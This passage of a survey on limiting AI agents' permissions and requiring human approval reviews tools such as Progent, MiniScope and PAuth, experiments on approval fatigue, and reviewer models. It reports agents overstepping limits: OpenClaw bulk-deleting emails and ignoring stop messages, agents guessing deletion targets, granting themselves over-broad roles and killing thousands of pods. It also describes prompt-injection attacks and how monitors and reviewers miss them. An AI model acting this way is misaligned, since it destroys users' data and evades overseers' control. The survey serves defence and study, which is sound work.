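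*Bounded Agents* (2026) puts the rule that delegation can only narrow a grant into exact form. A scope S has four parts: the permitted resources R, the permitted types of action A, the permitted classes of data D, and the forbidden combinations of actions X. When an agent with scope S₁ hands work to a helper with scope S₂, the helper works under

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

Suppose the repair agent may read and evict pods in the "training" and "testing" namespaces, and the helper's own scope lets it read and delete pods in "training" and "billing". The helper can then only read pods in "training". Both agents' lists of forbidden combinations also apply to the helper.

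Wei and Xiong compared 55 recent systems with a model of access control that covers grants, plans, delegation, data flow and changes over time. They found good solutions for each part but no system that covered all five. An operator would therefore have to combine several systems.

### How to judge these systems

A system that refused every tool call would stop every attack but would be useless. Researchers therefore measure both attack success, the share of planted attacks that achieve their goal, and task completion, the share of legitimate tasks that the agent finishes. Task completion misses some false refusals, in which the system blocks a legitimate call or task, because the agent may find another way to finish.

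Operators also need to know how much excess privilege remains, how often the system interrupts a person, and how much delay it adds. Surapani and colleagues also judge a system by whether someone can trace each action to a person who delegated it and challenge the action afterwards. A system could block every attack in a benchmark and still fail this test if its logs didn't record who requested each action.

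### Policies checked at each tool call

Progent compares every tool call with a policy, a list of rules about tools and their arguments. It blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice:

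1. The first policy allows only one kind of call, a search for emails from Alice with the right subject line.
2. Alice's email asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes rules that allow reading email and posting to Slack. These expand the policy, so they need approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, "alice". The model narrows the posting rule to that recipient, and Progent applies the change automatically.
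4. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If this fools the model into proposing a rule for sending email, the approver can refuse. Without that rule, Progent blocks the call.

The distinction between narrowing and expanding has an exact definition. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. Progent applies a new policy P′ automatically only if

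A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

An SMT solver, a program that checks whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions, searches for a call that P′ allows and P does not. If one exists, the change is an expansion. This comparison doesn't use a language model, so a planted instruction can't influence it.

Shi and colleagues trust the user's request, the policy check and the approver, but not the agent's model or anything its tools return. An organisation can write fixed rules that take priority over the generated ones. When Progent blocks a call, it returns an error message by default, so that the agent can look for another way to finish. It can instead stop the agent or ask the user.

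Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% without a defence to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks with malicious instructions planted in the data. On ASB, another benchmark of planted instructions, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it on both benchmarks. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions resembled those of legitimate ones.

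The approver in these tests accepted every expansion, which Shi and colleagues chose as a worst case. The low attack rates therefore depend on the policy-writing model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, rarely proposing a harmful rule, rather than on the solver's guarantee. Attack success on AgentDojo was 2.5% when the researchers kept the first policy fixed, and zero when a person reviewed every expansion. Only 6% of policy changes were expansions, so the reviewer had fairly little to read.

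Progent first appeared in 2025, and GPT-4o is now an old model. Newer models resist planted instructions better on their own, so a defence has less to add. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that malicious tool results may loosen the policy during an update. Progent's approval requirement guards against this only if the approver refuses the change. To deal with misleading tools, *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and Giloni, 2026) works out what each tool does before deployment, using the tool's code and records of its use rather than its description. It then limits the agent to the tools it needs at each step. The paper reports that this greatly reduced attack success on AgentDojo while keeping task completion high, and that the system resisted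 attacks through tool descriptions.

### Permissions from an application's own scopes

A language model can make mistakes when it writes the policy. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) introduces a system that uses permissions applications already define. Services such as Gmail and Slack use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give another program limited access without sharing a password. Each OAuth scope covers a particular set of operations.

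Suppose an email service has one scope for reading, a wider one for reading and labelling, and a full one that also allows deletion. When an agent submits a plan to read and label some messages, MiniScope determines that the middle scope is enough and prompts the user to grant it. If the agent later tries to delete a message, MiniScope blocks the call unless the user approves the full scope. The agent never receives the user's credentials.

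MiniScope treats a scope that covers more tools as more sensitive. It finds the least sensitive set of scopes that covers the plan using integer programming, a standard mathematical method for choosing among yes-or-no options. Sometimes two sets of permissions are both sufficient and neither contains the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope picks between them with a cost model, without discussing whether there is only one best answer. Someone has to decide, for example, whether permission to restart a server is worse than permission to move its applications.

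Zhu and colleagues trust the user's decisions and the services' descriptions of their own tools, but not the agent's model, even though the agent supplies the plan. A hijacked agent can therefore submit a plan that includes deletion, and MiniScope will correctly calculate the permissions for it, so the user has to notice that the request makes no sense.

Their evaluation used invented requests for ten real applications and measured permissions, delay and user effort. Commercial language models that chose the permissions directly were 70–83% optimal by the researchers' measure, and open models only 20–34%. MiniScope added at most 7% to the running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the confirmation rate for users ranged from 18% to 60%, depending on the kind of user.

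MiniScope can't separate two operations that a service puts in one scope. That would be a serious limit for the broker in the earlier example if it restarted machines at Akamai, where the token that allows a restart also allows deletion.

### Permissions from the wording of the task

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that OAuth scopes are unsuitable for specific tasks. If a user asks an agent to send Bob $100, a scope can allow transfers but can't limit the agent to that recipient and amount. In the paper's system, PAuth, the bank receives the task and works out which call the task implies.

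The main example is "pay a quarter of my Citi balance using my Chase account". Chase's language model derives a formula for the expected call from this sentence, in which Chase transfers a quarter of the Citi balance to Citi. Citi reports the balance in a signed message that the agent can't alter. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a transfer of $100 to Citi. If the agent asks to transfer $101, or to pay anyone else, Chase asks the user.

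With PAuth, the user never writes a policy but must review the task before submitting it. PAuth also depends on each service to report its own data truthfully and on each service's language model to translate the task correctly. Even a completely compromised agent cannot make an unapproved call outside the task.

Sharma and colleagues extended AgentDojo to build a benchmark of 100 legitimate tasks and 634 malicious calls. The malicious calls changed amounts or recipients, substituted tools or skipped conditions that the user had set. PAuth accepted all 100 tasks and blocked all 634 calls. With no false refusals in 100 tasks, the true rate on similar tasks could still be as high as about 3%. The larger uncertainty is whether real tasks are as precise as those in the benchmark, because the researchers assume that the user's request is unambiguous.

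Many operations tasks, such as "find out why gpu-17 keeps failing and fix it", don't imply a definite call the way "restart gpu-17 once its jobs have moved" does. For a task like this, PAuth would have to refer many of the calls back to the user, one at a time.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tests a way to set permissions from less exact descriptions. The design, which Noyan proposed earlier in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, has three layers. A fixed list for each department limits the permissions its agents may hold. A small language model trained as a classifier reads the task and predicts which permissions it needs. Rules then remove dangerous combinations, such as permission to both read a database and send requests to the internet. People write the department lists and the rules from company policy.

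The data consist of 600 task descriptions from an invented company, each labelled with the permissions it needs out of a possible 15. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 and tested it on the other 100. Each permission counts for 3, 2 or 1 points according to risk, so an agent that holds all 15 scores 31. On average, the department list alone removed 8.65 points (27.9%), and the list and classifier together removed 26.15 (84.4%).

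The 84.4% figure overstates how well the system works. An agent with no permissions would score 100%, because the measure also counts the removal of permissions that the task needed. The list and classifier together left 23% of tasks without at least one permission they needed. Noyan had set a standard before the experiment: fewer than 10% of tasks should lack a needed permission, and the share of correct grants, averaged across permissions, should be at least 90%. No setting met both conditions. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, tested as an alternative classifier, left only 11% of tasks without a needed permission at its main setting, but granted at least one unnecessary permission in 42%.

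The combination rules removed no further permissions when the classifier worked, because it never granted a forbidden pair. When applied directly to the department lists, the rules blocked 28 of the data department's 90 tasks. The rules forbid combining internet access with reading uploaded files, but those tasks needed only internet access and never read an uploaded file. It would be better to check combinations as the agent works and block only the second action, though Noyan did not test this.

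A refused task can fail or go to a person for extra permissions. Operators can sensibly start with a mode that only records what the system would have refused, to find out how many needed permissions are missing before they enforce anything. The experiment measured which permissions remained and did not test whether real attacks succeeded.

### Hiding risky tools until the agent needs them

An agent that summarises emails doesn't need a tool for sending them. Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, propose leaving such a tool off the agent's list of available tools until the task requires it and a trusted source has authorised it. For each tool, a developer writes down what must be true before it is used, what using it changes, how risky it is and what authorisation it needs. The tool for sending email might become available only after the user has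 confirmed the recipient.

The system also looks for a safer route to the goal. It gives each possible sequence of tools a score and prefers the lowest:

score = number of steps + λ × total risk

Low-risk tools count as 0, medium-risk tools as 1 and high-risk tools as 4. The operator chooses λ, which sets how strongly the system avoids risk. Suppose an agent can recover a server with one forced power-off, labelled high-risk. It could instead read the server's state, evict its jobs and restart it gracefully, with the last two steps labelled medium-risk. If λ is 0, the forced power-off scores 1 and the longer route 3, so the system chooses the power-off. With the default of λ = 2, the power-off scores 9 and the longer route 7, so it chooses the longer route.

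The agent usually has no refusal to deal with, because the tool is unavailable. This can still block legitimate work, so Iyer and Suresh Babu also define a measure of tasks that fail because a necessary tool never appeared. On their own benchmark, RiskGate, the system prevented all unauthorised exposure of high-risk tools and all planted attempts to use them, while agents still completed the tasks that needed authorisation. Tests with seven language models showed the same pattern.

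The defence failed when planted text could forge the authorisation. If an email saying "the recipient is confirmed" can mark the recipient as confirmed, an attacker can gain access to the sending tool. The confirmation has to come from the user or from software that does not copy outside text. The system also can't prevent the agent from misusing a tool once it has access, for instance by restarting the wrong server.

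### Elastic least privilege

These systems decide whether an agent may have a permission, but most don't show it that one way of doing a task needs more authority than another, or encourage it to give permissions back. In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed elastic least privilege, which gives permissions a price that an agent pays from a budget for as long as it holds them. Researchers first suggested similar prices in 2004, for people in the US intelligence community. An agent can consider the price at every step without getting tired, but it has no built-in reason to save, so other software has to enforce the budget.

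Each agent starts with a baseline, a small set of permissions that it always holds and that don't count against its budget. Its owner also sets an envelope, the largest set of permissions it can receive without a change of policy. The organisation's security staff set a ceiling by naming the permissions and combinations of permissions that no agent may hold. The agent receives anything above the baseline on a lease, which ends after a set time, when the agent gives it up or when its budget runs out. The software that issues credentials enforces all of this, whatever the agent's model does.

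The cost per minute is

cost = 1 / (1 − p) × Σ hᵢwᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of each permission above the baseline, with 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor hᵢ starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes repeated requests. The proximity p is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already has.

In the worked example, the coding assistant's baseline lets it read public issues on GitHub, so it has already been exposed to untrusted text. That is one of the three properties in Meta's Rule of Two, which is part of the ceiling, so p is 1/3 and the multiplier is 1.5. Permission to write to a public repository adds a second property, the ability to change things, which doubles the multiplier to 3.

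| Permissions held above the baseline | Total weight | Multiplier | Cost per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read one public repository's code | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Read and write the code | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Read, write and administer the repository | 13 | 3 | 39 |

The last row only illustrates the weight of 9, because the ceiling in this example forbids administrative changes. A request that gave the session all three properties would raise p to 1 and make the cost infinite. The software refuses such a request before calculating its cost.

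The assistant has to fix a failing build. It reads the code for six minutes at 1.5 units a minute, then requests write access. Because this is its second request, hᵢ for the write permission is about 1.22, so holding both permissions uses about 14 units a minute instead of 12. It finishes after another six minutes and gives up both permissions, having used 93 units. If it had requested both at the start and kept them for 20 minutes, it would have used 240. In the example, the budget holds up to 600 units and refills at 5 a minute.

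A budget limits how long an agent holds a permission, so it does little to prevent harm that takes seconds. Even at 39 units a minute, the nine-second PocketOS deletion would have used about 6 units. Parkinson and colleagues therefore say that permissions whose misuse can't be undone belong in the ceiling or need approval for each use. The scheme also assumes that every credential the agent can reach passes through the issuing software. An agent that found a forgotten token in a file, such as the one at PocketOS, could use it without drawing on its budget.

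Elastic least privilege is a proposal that nobody has tested in full. The numbers in the example come from a simulation with chosen settings. An experiment in the same month tested one part of the proposal, which is to show an agent how powerful its tools are. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on the 544 scenarios of ToolPrivBench. They put a label on each tool, such as "administer, cost 9/10", but did not enforce the costs.

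Labels had the largest effect on Qwen3.5-397B, which used a powerful tool before trying all the narrow ones in 38.4% of scenarios without labels and 19.1% with them. Much of this drop was only delay, because the share of scenarios in which it used a powerful tool at any point fell much less, from 77.2% to 73.0%. Adding an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool reduced that share to 39.3%, and the share of scenarios it completed without any powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. With DeepSeek-v3.2, labels alone increased the share of scenarios in which it used a powerful tool at any point from 62.9% to 71.3%. Labels may therefore help, but they can't replace enforcement.

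### When the system misunderstands the task

The main objection to setting permissions for each task is that something has to work out what the task needs. If a model misreads the request, or an attacker misleads it, the system will enforce the wrong permissions.

Accidental misreadings are common enough to matter. In Noyan's test, they left 23% of tasks without a needed permission. Other misreadings give the agent permissions it doesn't need. An operator can prevent some of these by tuning the system to grant less when it is unsure, but more work then stops, which makes this a bad trade-off during an outage.

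An attacker has less influence if the system sets the permissions before reading any outside text. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a coding system that predicts the necessary permissions before any repository text or tool output is available, then makes them the upper limit for the whole task, including any helper agents. Progent's fixed first policy cut attack success from 39.9% to 2.5% without using any information from the data, which suggests that this approach can work well.

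Operations agents make this harder, because their tasks often come from alerts and tickets. If a ticket quotes an error message that an outsider wrote, the task description is untrusted. Noyan acknowledges that the classifier will grant too much when someone has poisoned the description. An operator could reduce this risk by building the description from a server's name and a fault code instead of the ticket's free text. That works for known faults but discards information that may be essential for an unfamiliar one. A person can also approve unusual requests, although people who see too many tend to stop reading them.

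The remaining protection is a fixed role that the task system can't change, which limits the agent's permissions much like a permissions boundary in AWS. A mistake about the task can't give the agent anything outside that role, but this helps little if the role is broad. In Noyan's test, the department list alone left 72% of the weighted exposure. The combination rules would still apply if an attacker completely fooled the classifier, but they reduced the lists of only three of the six departments, by 11.5% to 13.6% of their weight.

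The agent repairing gpu-17 already has a narrow role. Even if a malicious ticket caused the task system to approve every available permission, Kubernetes would still deny the agent access to secrets, and the broker would restart only empty GPU servers. The objection is therefore a good reason not to give an agent a broad role and rely on the task system to narrow it. When the role is already narrow, a mistake in the task-based limits can stop work but can't give the agent permissions outside its role, so the objection is a much weaker reason to avoid those limits.

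## Human approval of risky actions

The broker in the gpu-17 example restarts an empty server without human approval because its checks leave little that could go wrong. Deleting a storage volume, however, is safe only if nobody still needs the data, and a short list of rules can't determine that. An operator can withhold permission to delete volumes altogether, or let the agent request a deletion and have a person decide.

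### What counts as an approval step

An approval step blocks an action until a person or a separate reviewer agrees to it. Software outside the agent has to enforce the block. For example, if an agent asks to delete a volume, the storage system or a program in front of it holds the request, and the volume is kept if nobody answers.

A notification tells an administrator about a deletion, but the deletion goes ahead whether or not the administrator reads the message. A review of the logs the next morning also happens after the event. Both are useful for actions that the operator can undo.

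An instruction to "ask first" leaves the agent to decide whether to ask, so it is not an approval step. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". According to her posts, reproduced in Willison (2026), the agent lost this instruction when her large inbox triggered compaction, in which the agent's software shortens the earlier text in its context to make room for more. The agent then began deleting old emails in bulk, and carried on after she sent three messages telling it to stop. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and shut down the agent's processes.

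Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, writes that the agent deleted Yue's entire inbox, but Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* puts the loss at hundreds of emails. The same instruction had worked for weeks on Yue's small test inbox, but that test couldn't reveal the problem because the inbox never filled the agent's context.

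Afterwards the agent told her that it had saved a permanent rule to get approval before acting, but this was just another instruction, stored in a different place. Permission to read messages but not delete them would have been enough for the job she gave it. If she had wanted it to delete some messages, the mail service could have held each deletion until she confirmed it.

### Which actions need approval

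*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate that first blocks anything on a list of forbidden actions, then lets low-risk actions run, and sends the rest to a person. The framework sorts actions by whether somebody can undo them and how much damage a mistake would do.

Changes to permissions need separate treatment. An administrator can take a role away again in seconds, but the account that held it may already have created another account or copied a key. For the company with 200 GPU servers, the sorting might look like this:

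| Action | Can the operator undo it? | What a mistake could affect | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an error log | There is nothing to undo | One log | No approval |
| Restart an empty GPU server | Yes | One server | No approval, but the broker checks the request |
| Evict the jobs on 40 servers at once | Partly, since jobs lose unsaved work | A fifth of the cluster | Approval |
| Delete a storage volume | Only if the system delays deletion | Everyone who uses the data | Approval |
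| Give another account a new role | Yes, but the account may have used it | Everything the role covers | Approval by security staff |
| Change the agent's own role | Yes, but the agent may have used it | Possibly the whole cluster | Forbidden |

The command alone doesn't always determine which row applies. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident from the company's internal log in which a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Cancelling a job the user has named is routine, but this agent had guessed the target, and the job could have been somebody else's.

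An operator can shorten the list of actions that need approval by making more of them reversible. If the storage system keeps deleted volumes for a week, a mistaken deletion causes some downtime, so a notification may be enough in place of approval.

### What the approver needs to see

A prompt that reads "Delete volume 7f3a? Yes / No" gives the approver no basis for a decision. The approver needs the exact command, its target, its effects and a way to undo it. For a volume, the approver needs to know which application uses it, whether the application is live, whether the command also deletes the backups, and how long a restoration would take. The agent at PocketOS guessed that its deletion would affect only the test environment. A prompt that named the live database would have given a person the chance to correct that guess.

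Approval prompts often don't show what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. In 31 of them, the user had approved a prompt that showed a command but not its effect on the files. One such command was "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

The description that the human approver reads should come from the software that recorded the request rather than from the agent, because an agent that has misunderstood its target will repeat the mistake in its description. The approval should cover only the command shown on the screen, so that any later change to the arguments requires a new approval.

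In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much the content of a prompt matters. They divided 80 volunteers into four groups, each given a different kind of prompt. Each volunteer judged 12 agent requests, half of which broke a restriction the user had set.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
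|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from arranging it better could be chance, because each group had only 20 people. Even with the best prompt, volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half the requests they reviewed were unsafe, so they had much more reason to be suspicious than an administrator who sees one unsafe request in a thousand.

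### Two-person approval

For the most dangerous actions, an operator can require two people to agree. The US standards agency NIST includes this in its catalogue of security controls and lets each organisation choose which commands it applies to. In the text reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, NIST suggests rotating the duty so that two people can't easily collude. It also tells organisations to consider the risk of waiting when safety requires an immediate response. If the cooling fails at night, a hall of servers may overheat before a second person can approve the response.

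A related control, *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*, requires both people who approve a system change to have the skill to judge whether it is correct. For example, a second approver who can't read firewall rules delays a firewall change and adds very little protection.

If each of two approvers missed 24.2% of unsafe requests, as in the best group above, and their mistakes were independent, both would miss the same unsafe request about 6% of the time (0.242²). In practice their mistakes won't be independent, because they see the same prompt and each may assume that the other has checked it properly. Having the second approver decide without knowing the first one's answer would help.

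The rule also has to define who counts as a person. In the Kiro incident, the engineers did not need the usual second approval, according to the Financial Times report that The Decoder summarises. Amazon told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts, but it asks the engineer who is already using it. The rule should therefore count an agent and the engineer who started it as one person. The peer review that Amazon introduced afterwards has the same gap because, as The Stack noticed, the company did not specify who counts as a peer.

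An agent must never approve its own request, because whatever led it to propose the wrong action, such as a misread log or a planted instruction, is still in its context when it reviews the proposal. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, add that an agent built to finish a task is under pressure to treat the approval as an obstacle.

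To keep the two roles apart, the approver should confirm on a separate device, because an agent on an administrator's laptop could approve its own request through a browser that is already logged in. The agent must also be unable to turn off the approval requirement. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a mode that skips permission prompts, but a project's own settings file can't turn it on, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Otherwise, an agent with permission to edit the project's files might turn the mode on for the next session.

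### The 93% figure and approval fatigue

An approval step provides no protection if the approver agrees to everything. Parkinson and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. The figure comes from an article on the tool's auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions instead of the user. The article presents it as evidence of approval fatigue, which it describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve, but doesn't give the number of users, the period or the kinds of command. A later Anthropic article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the rate at 97%.

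Neither number shows that people approve carelessly. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of prompts, almost as many as someone who approves every prompt without reading it. An approval rate of 93% is compatible with good judgement, and it doesn't measure how many dangerous commands were approved. It also comes from programmers, whose prompts may be more or less routine than those in a data centre.

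The later article has better evidence. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They were evidently willing to refuse when asked about the direction of their work, though a user may reject a plan because of taste rather than safety.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

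This is direct evidence of fatigue, but a careful administrator would probably catch more than 13.6%. The testers worked in a test environment, where a destructive command would have done them no harm. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing human approval with its own product. The fall from 17% to 5% over a session is harder to dismiss, because the testers had just as little at stake at the start.

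The pattern is older than AI agents and also occurred with Windows permission prompts. Hossain and colleagues summarise three studies. In a 2010 field experiment, Böhme and Köpsell found that people tend to accept a consent dialog without much thought if it resembles familiar boilerplate. Felt and colleagues found in 2012 that few people paid attention to or understood the permission screens Android showed when they installed an app. More encouragingly, Akhawe and Felt's large 2013 study of browser warnings found that a warning's effect depends strongly on its design. An operator who wants people to read a prompt should therefore make it look different from routine ones and show it rarely.

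Too many prompts can also lead people to remove the approval step. In 80 of the 290 incident reports about files, the user had told the agent to approve everything automatically, often because a session could otherwise involve hundreds of prompts. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in the mode that skips permission prompts.

### Rules that people write in advance

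A user could avoid most prompts by deciding once which kinds of action to allow. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, including 7 that nobody had asked for, such as permanently deleting an old timesheet. One group reviewed each action individually. For the second group, a model let 8 of the actions run and passed the other 10 to the user. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

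The people who wrote rules had the weakest protection, blocking about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the group that reviewed each action individually and 54% in the group with the model. They decided little in advance because they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the prompts arrived, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions, while the group without rules approved 40% of the same actions.

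Selection explains part of that difference. Participants who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts about it, so the approvals came from people who were more permissive. Selection can't explain the overall result, though, since the "never" rules count in favour of the group that wrote them. Perhaps people who had set a rule felt they had already taken care of safety, but Yan didn't test this.

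Unlike these participants, an operations team knows its systems and has time to plan. The result still suggests that a policy of mostly "ask" rules is poor. A team that can't decide in advance whether an agent may delete volumes is unlikely to find the decision easier when a prompt interrupts other work.

Software could instead learn from a person's past choices. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) reports a model that predicted users' decisions about personal data with 94.4% accuracy when its confidence was high. Without any history from the user, accuracy was 66.9%. A system like this saves effort, but if an administrator has approved 500 prompts without reading them, it will learn to approve the next one whether or not it is safe.

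### The load of reviewing every request

Suppose the agents in a data centre make 400 requests a day and a person needs 30 seconds to judge each one. That is a reasonable time for a prompt with some context, since the medians in Hossain and colleagues' experiment ran from 16 to 39 seconds. Reviewing everything takes

400 × 30 seconds = 12,000 seconds = 3 hours 20 minutes

If only 20 of the requests are irreversible and the person reviews only those, it takes

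20 × 30 seconds = 600 seconds = 10 minutes

Anthropic's testers caught only 5% of dangerous commands at the fiftieth request. Reviewing 400 requests a day takes almost half of somebody's working day, and the reviewer passes the fiftieth after 25 minutes. A reviewer who gets 20 requests a day never reaches that point.

The shorter review misses any harmful requests among the other 380. Some may be reversible but have wide effects, such as restarting half the servers during a busy hour. Others may change permissions, which is why the earlier table lists them as needing a person's approval too. The software that sorts the requests can also mislabel a deletion as harmless.

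Risky actions are hardest to catch when each step is acceptable on its own. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor only the totals of some invoices. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a file called report.csv, and the agent then requests approval to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know where the contents came from.

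Reviewing all 400 requests might not help much either. Suppose one in 200 of the 380 is harmful, or about two a day. A tired reviewer who catches 5% of the harmful requests would stop one roughly every ten days and would spend more than three hours a day on reviews.

Software can check for some of these sequences without the fatigue that affects human reviewers. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which files an agent made from which data and compares each new action with the user's restrictions. It flagged 107 of 120 test actions that broke a restriction. When it could also block actions, attacked runs ending in a forbidden action fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent, while completed legitimate runs fell only from 104 to 100. The monitor needs a full record of what the agent did, and when parts were missing, the agent completed only 77% of its legitimate runs.

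### Review by a second model

Vendors now offer a second AI model to review an agent's actions in place of the user. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 permission systems and five commercial agents. It found that the commercial agents tend to offer a model's judgement as the only alternative to constant approval prompts, and that users can't always control that judgement.

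In OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, most actions run inside a sandbox without review. When an action would go outside the sandbox, a separate agent approves or denies it and gives a reason. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI illustrate this with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay in the sandbox. The other 720 would each have required a person's approval, but they go to the reviewing agent instead, which denies 7. Codex then finds a safer route in 4 of those cases and stops to ask the user in the other 3.

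Claude Code's auto mode, the default on most individual and team plans since August 2026, works in a similar way. Its reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead the reviewer to a bad decision, or the results of the calls, which might contain planted text.

The vendors' own measurements are mostly good. OpenAI's reviewer denied 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the 1,053 testers saw, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers rejected only 6 of the dangerous commands that auto mode allowed and missed the other 110, so adding a tired human reviewer would have helped very little.

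An earlier version of the reviewer let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had exceeded what an employee wanted. Anthropic found that in the cases it missed, the reviewer had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, doesn't authorise overwriting a project's history.

An outside test on operations work gave much worse results. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents tasks such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files. The reviewers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. These figures can't be used to rank the products, because each reviewer judged a different set of actions.

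The reviewers approved out-of-scope actions mainly because nobody had told them the rules. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a restriction that appeared in neither the user's request nor any tool's output, such as a rule that users may delete only their own files. The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating the permitted environment, owner and project, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again. The reviewers approved 8–26% of the out-of-scope actions, down from 67–92%, and also blocked less legitimate work. When the agents received the sentence and repeated the tasks, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

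The benchmark's requests were deliberately vague, so error rates in ordinary use should be lower. A practical lesson for operators is still to write down which servers, owners and environments a task covers. A well-scoped role already contains much of that information. Switching to a stronger reviewing model did not reduce the errors in Codex or Qwen Code, which makes sense if missing information was the problem.

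The test also measures the effect of hiding tool results from the reviewer. A command to cancel job 4471 doesn't reveal whose job it is, and the agent may have learned that only from an earlier query. Reviewing models that were given the rules but not the results approved 60% of the out-of-scope cancellations, compared with 4% when the results were visible. Showing the results can expose the reviewer to text written by an attacker, so it would be safer to look up the job's owner separately and pass on only that field.

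Models that review actions can also be fooled into approving ones they should block. Anthropic writes that auto mode is not a drop-in replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and in a later article it still advises people to review such changes themselves. That advice is consistent with the testers' poor results if the reviewer has few requests and enough information about each. An operator could have a model review the 380 routine requests and leave the other 20 to a person.

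Two of the actions that auto mode's reviewer blocked inside Anthropic would have been serious in any data centre. In one, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. In the other, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full control of the cloud account. OpenAI's documentation describes its own version, *Auto-review*, as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The reviewer doesn't narrow the agent's credentials either, so a command it wrongly approves can do anything those credentials allow.

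## How broad permissions built up in ordinary software

Operators gave programs too much access long before they deployed AI agents. They repeatedly granted broad standing permissions, which a program keeps whether or not it is using them, because narrower ones would have taken more work. Some of these systems later became much safer and others barely changed, so their history gives some evidence about which remedies work.

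### Unix programs that ran as root

Traditional Unix mainly distinguished root from everyone else, as Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) describe in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*. A program that needed one privileged operation therefore usually ran as root, which let it perform all of them.

OpenSSH, the remote-login program mentioned earlier for its privilege separation, used to work this way. Its server ran a separate process for each connection, and that process kept root privileges for the whole session because it might need them at any moment, for example to open a terminal for the user or renew the encryption keys. This was simple to program, but a bug anywhere in the process could give an attacker root access to the machine. Provos and colleagues discuss five such bugs, three of which an attacker could exploit without logging in. One was in a compression library written by others,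 so no review of OpenSSH's own code would have found it.

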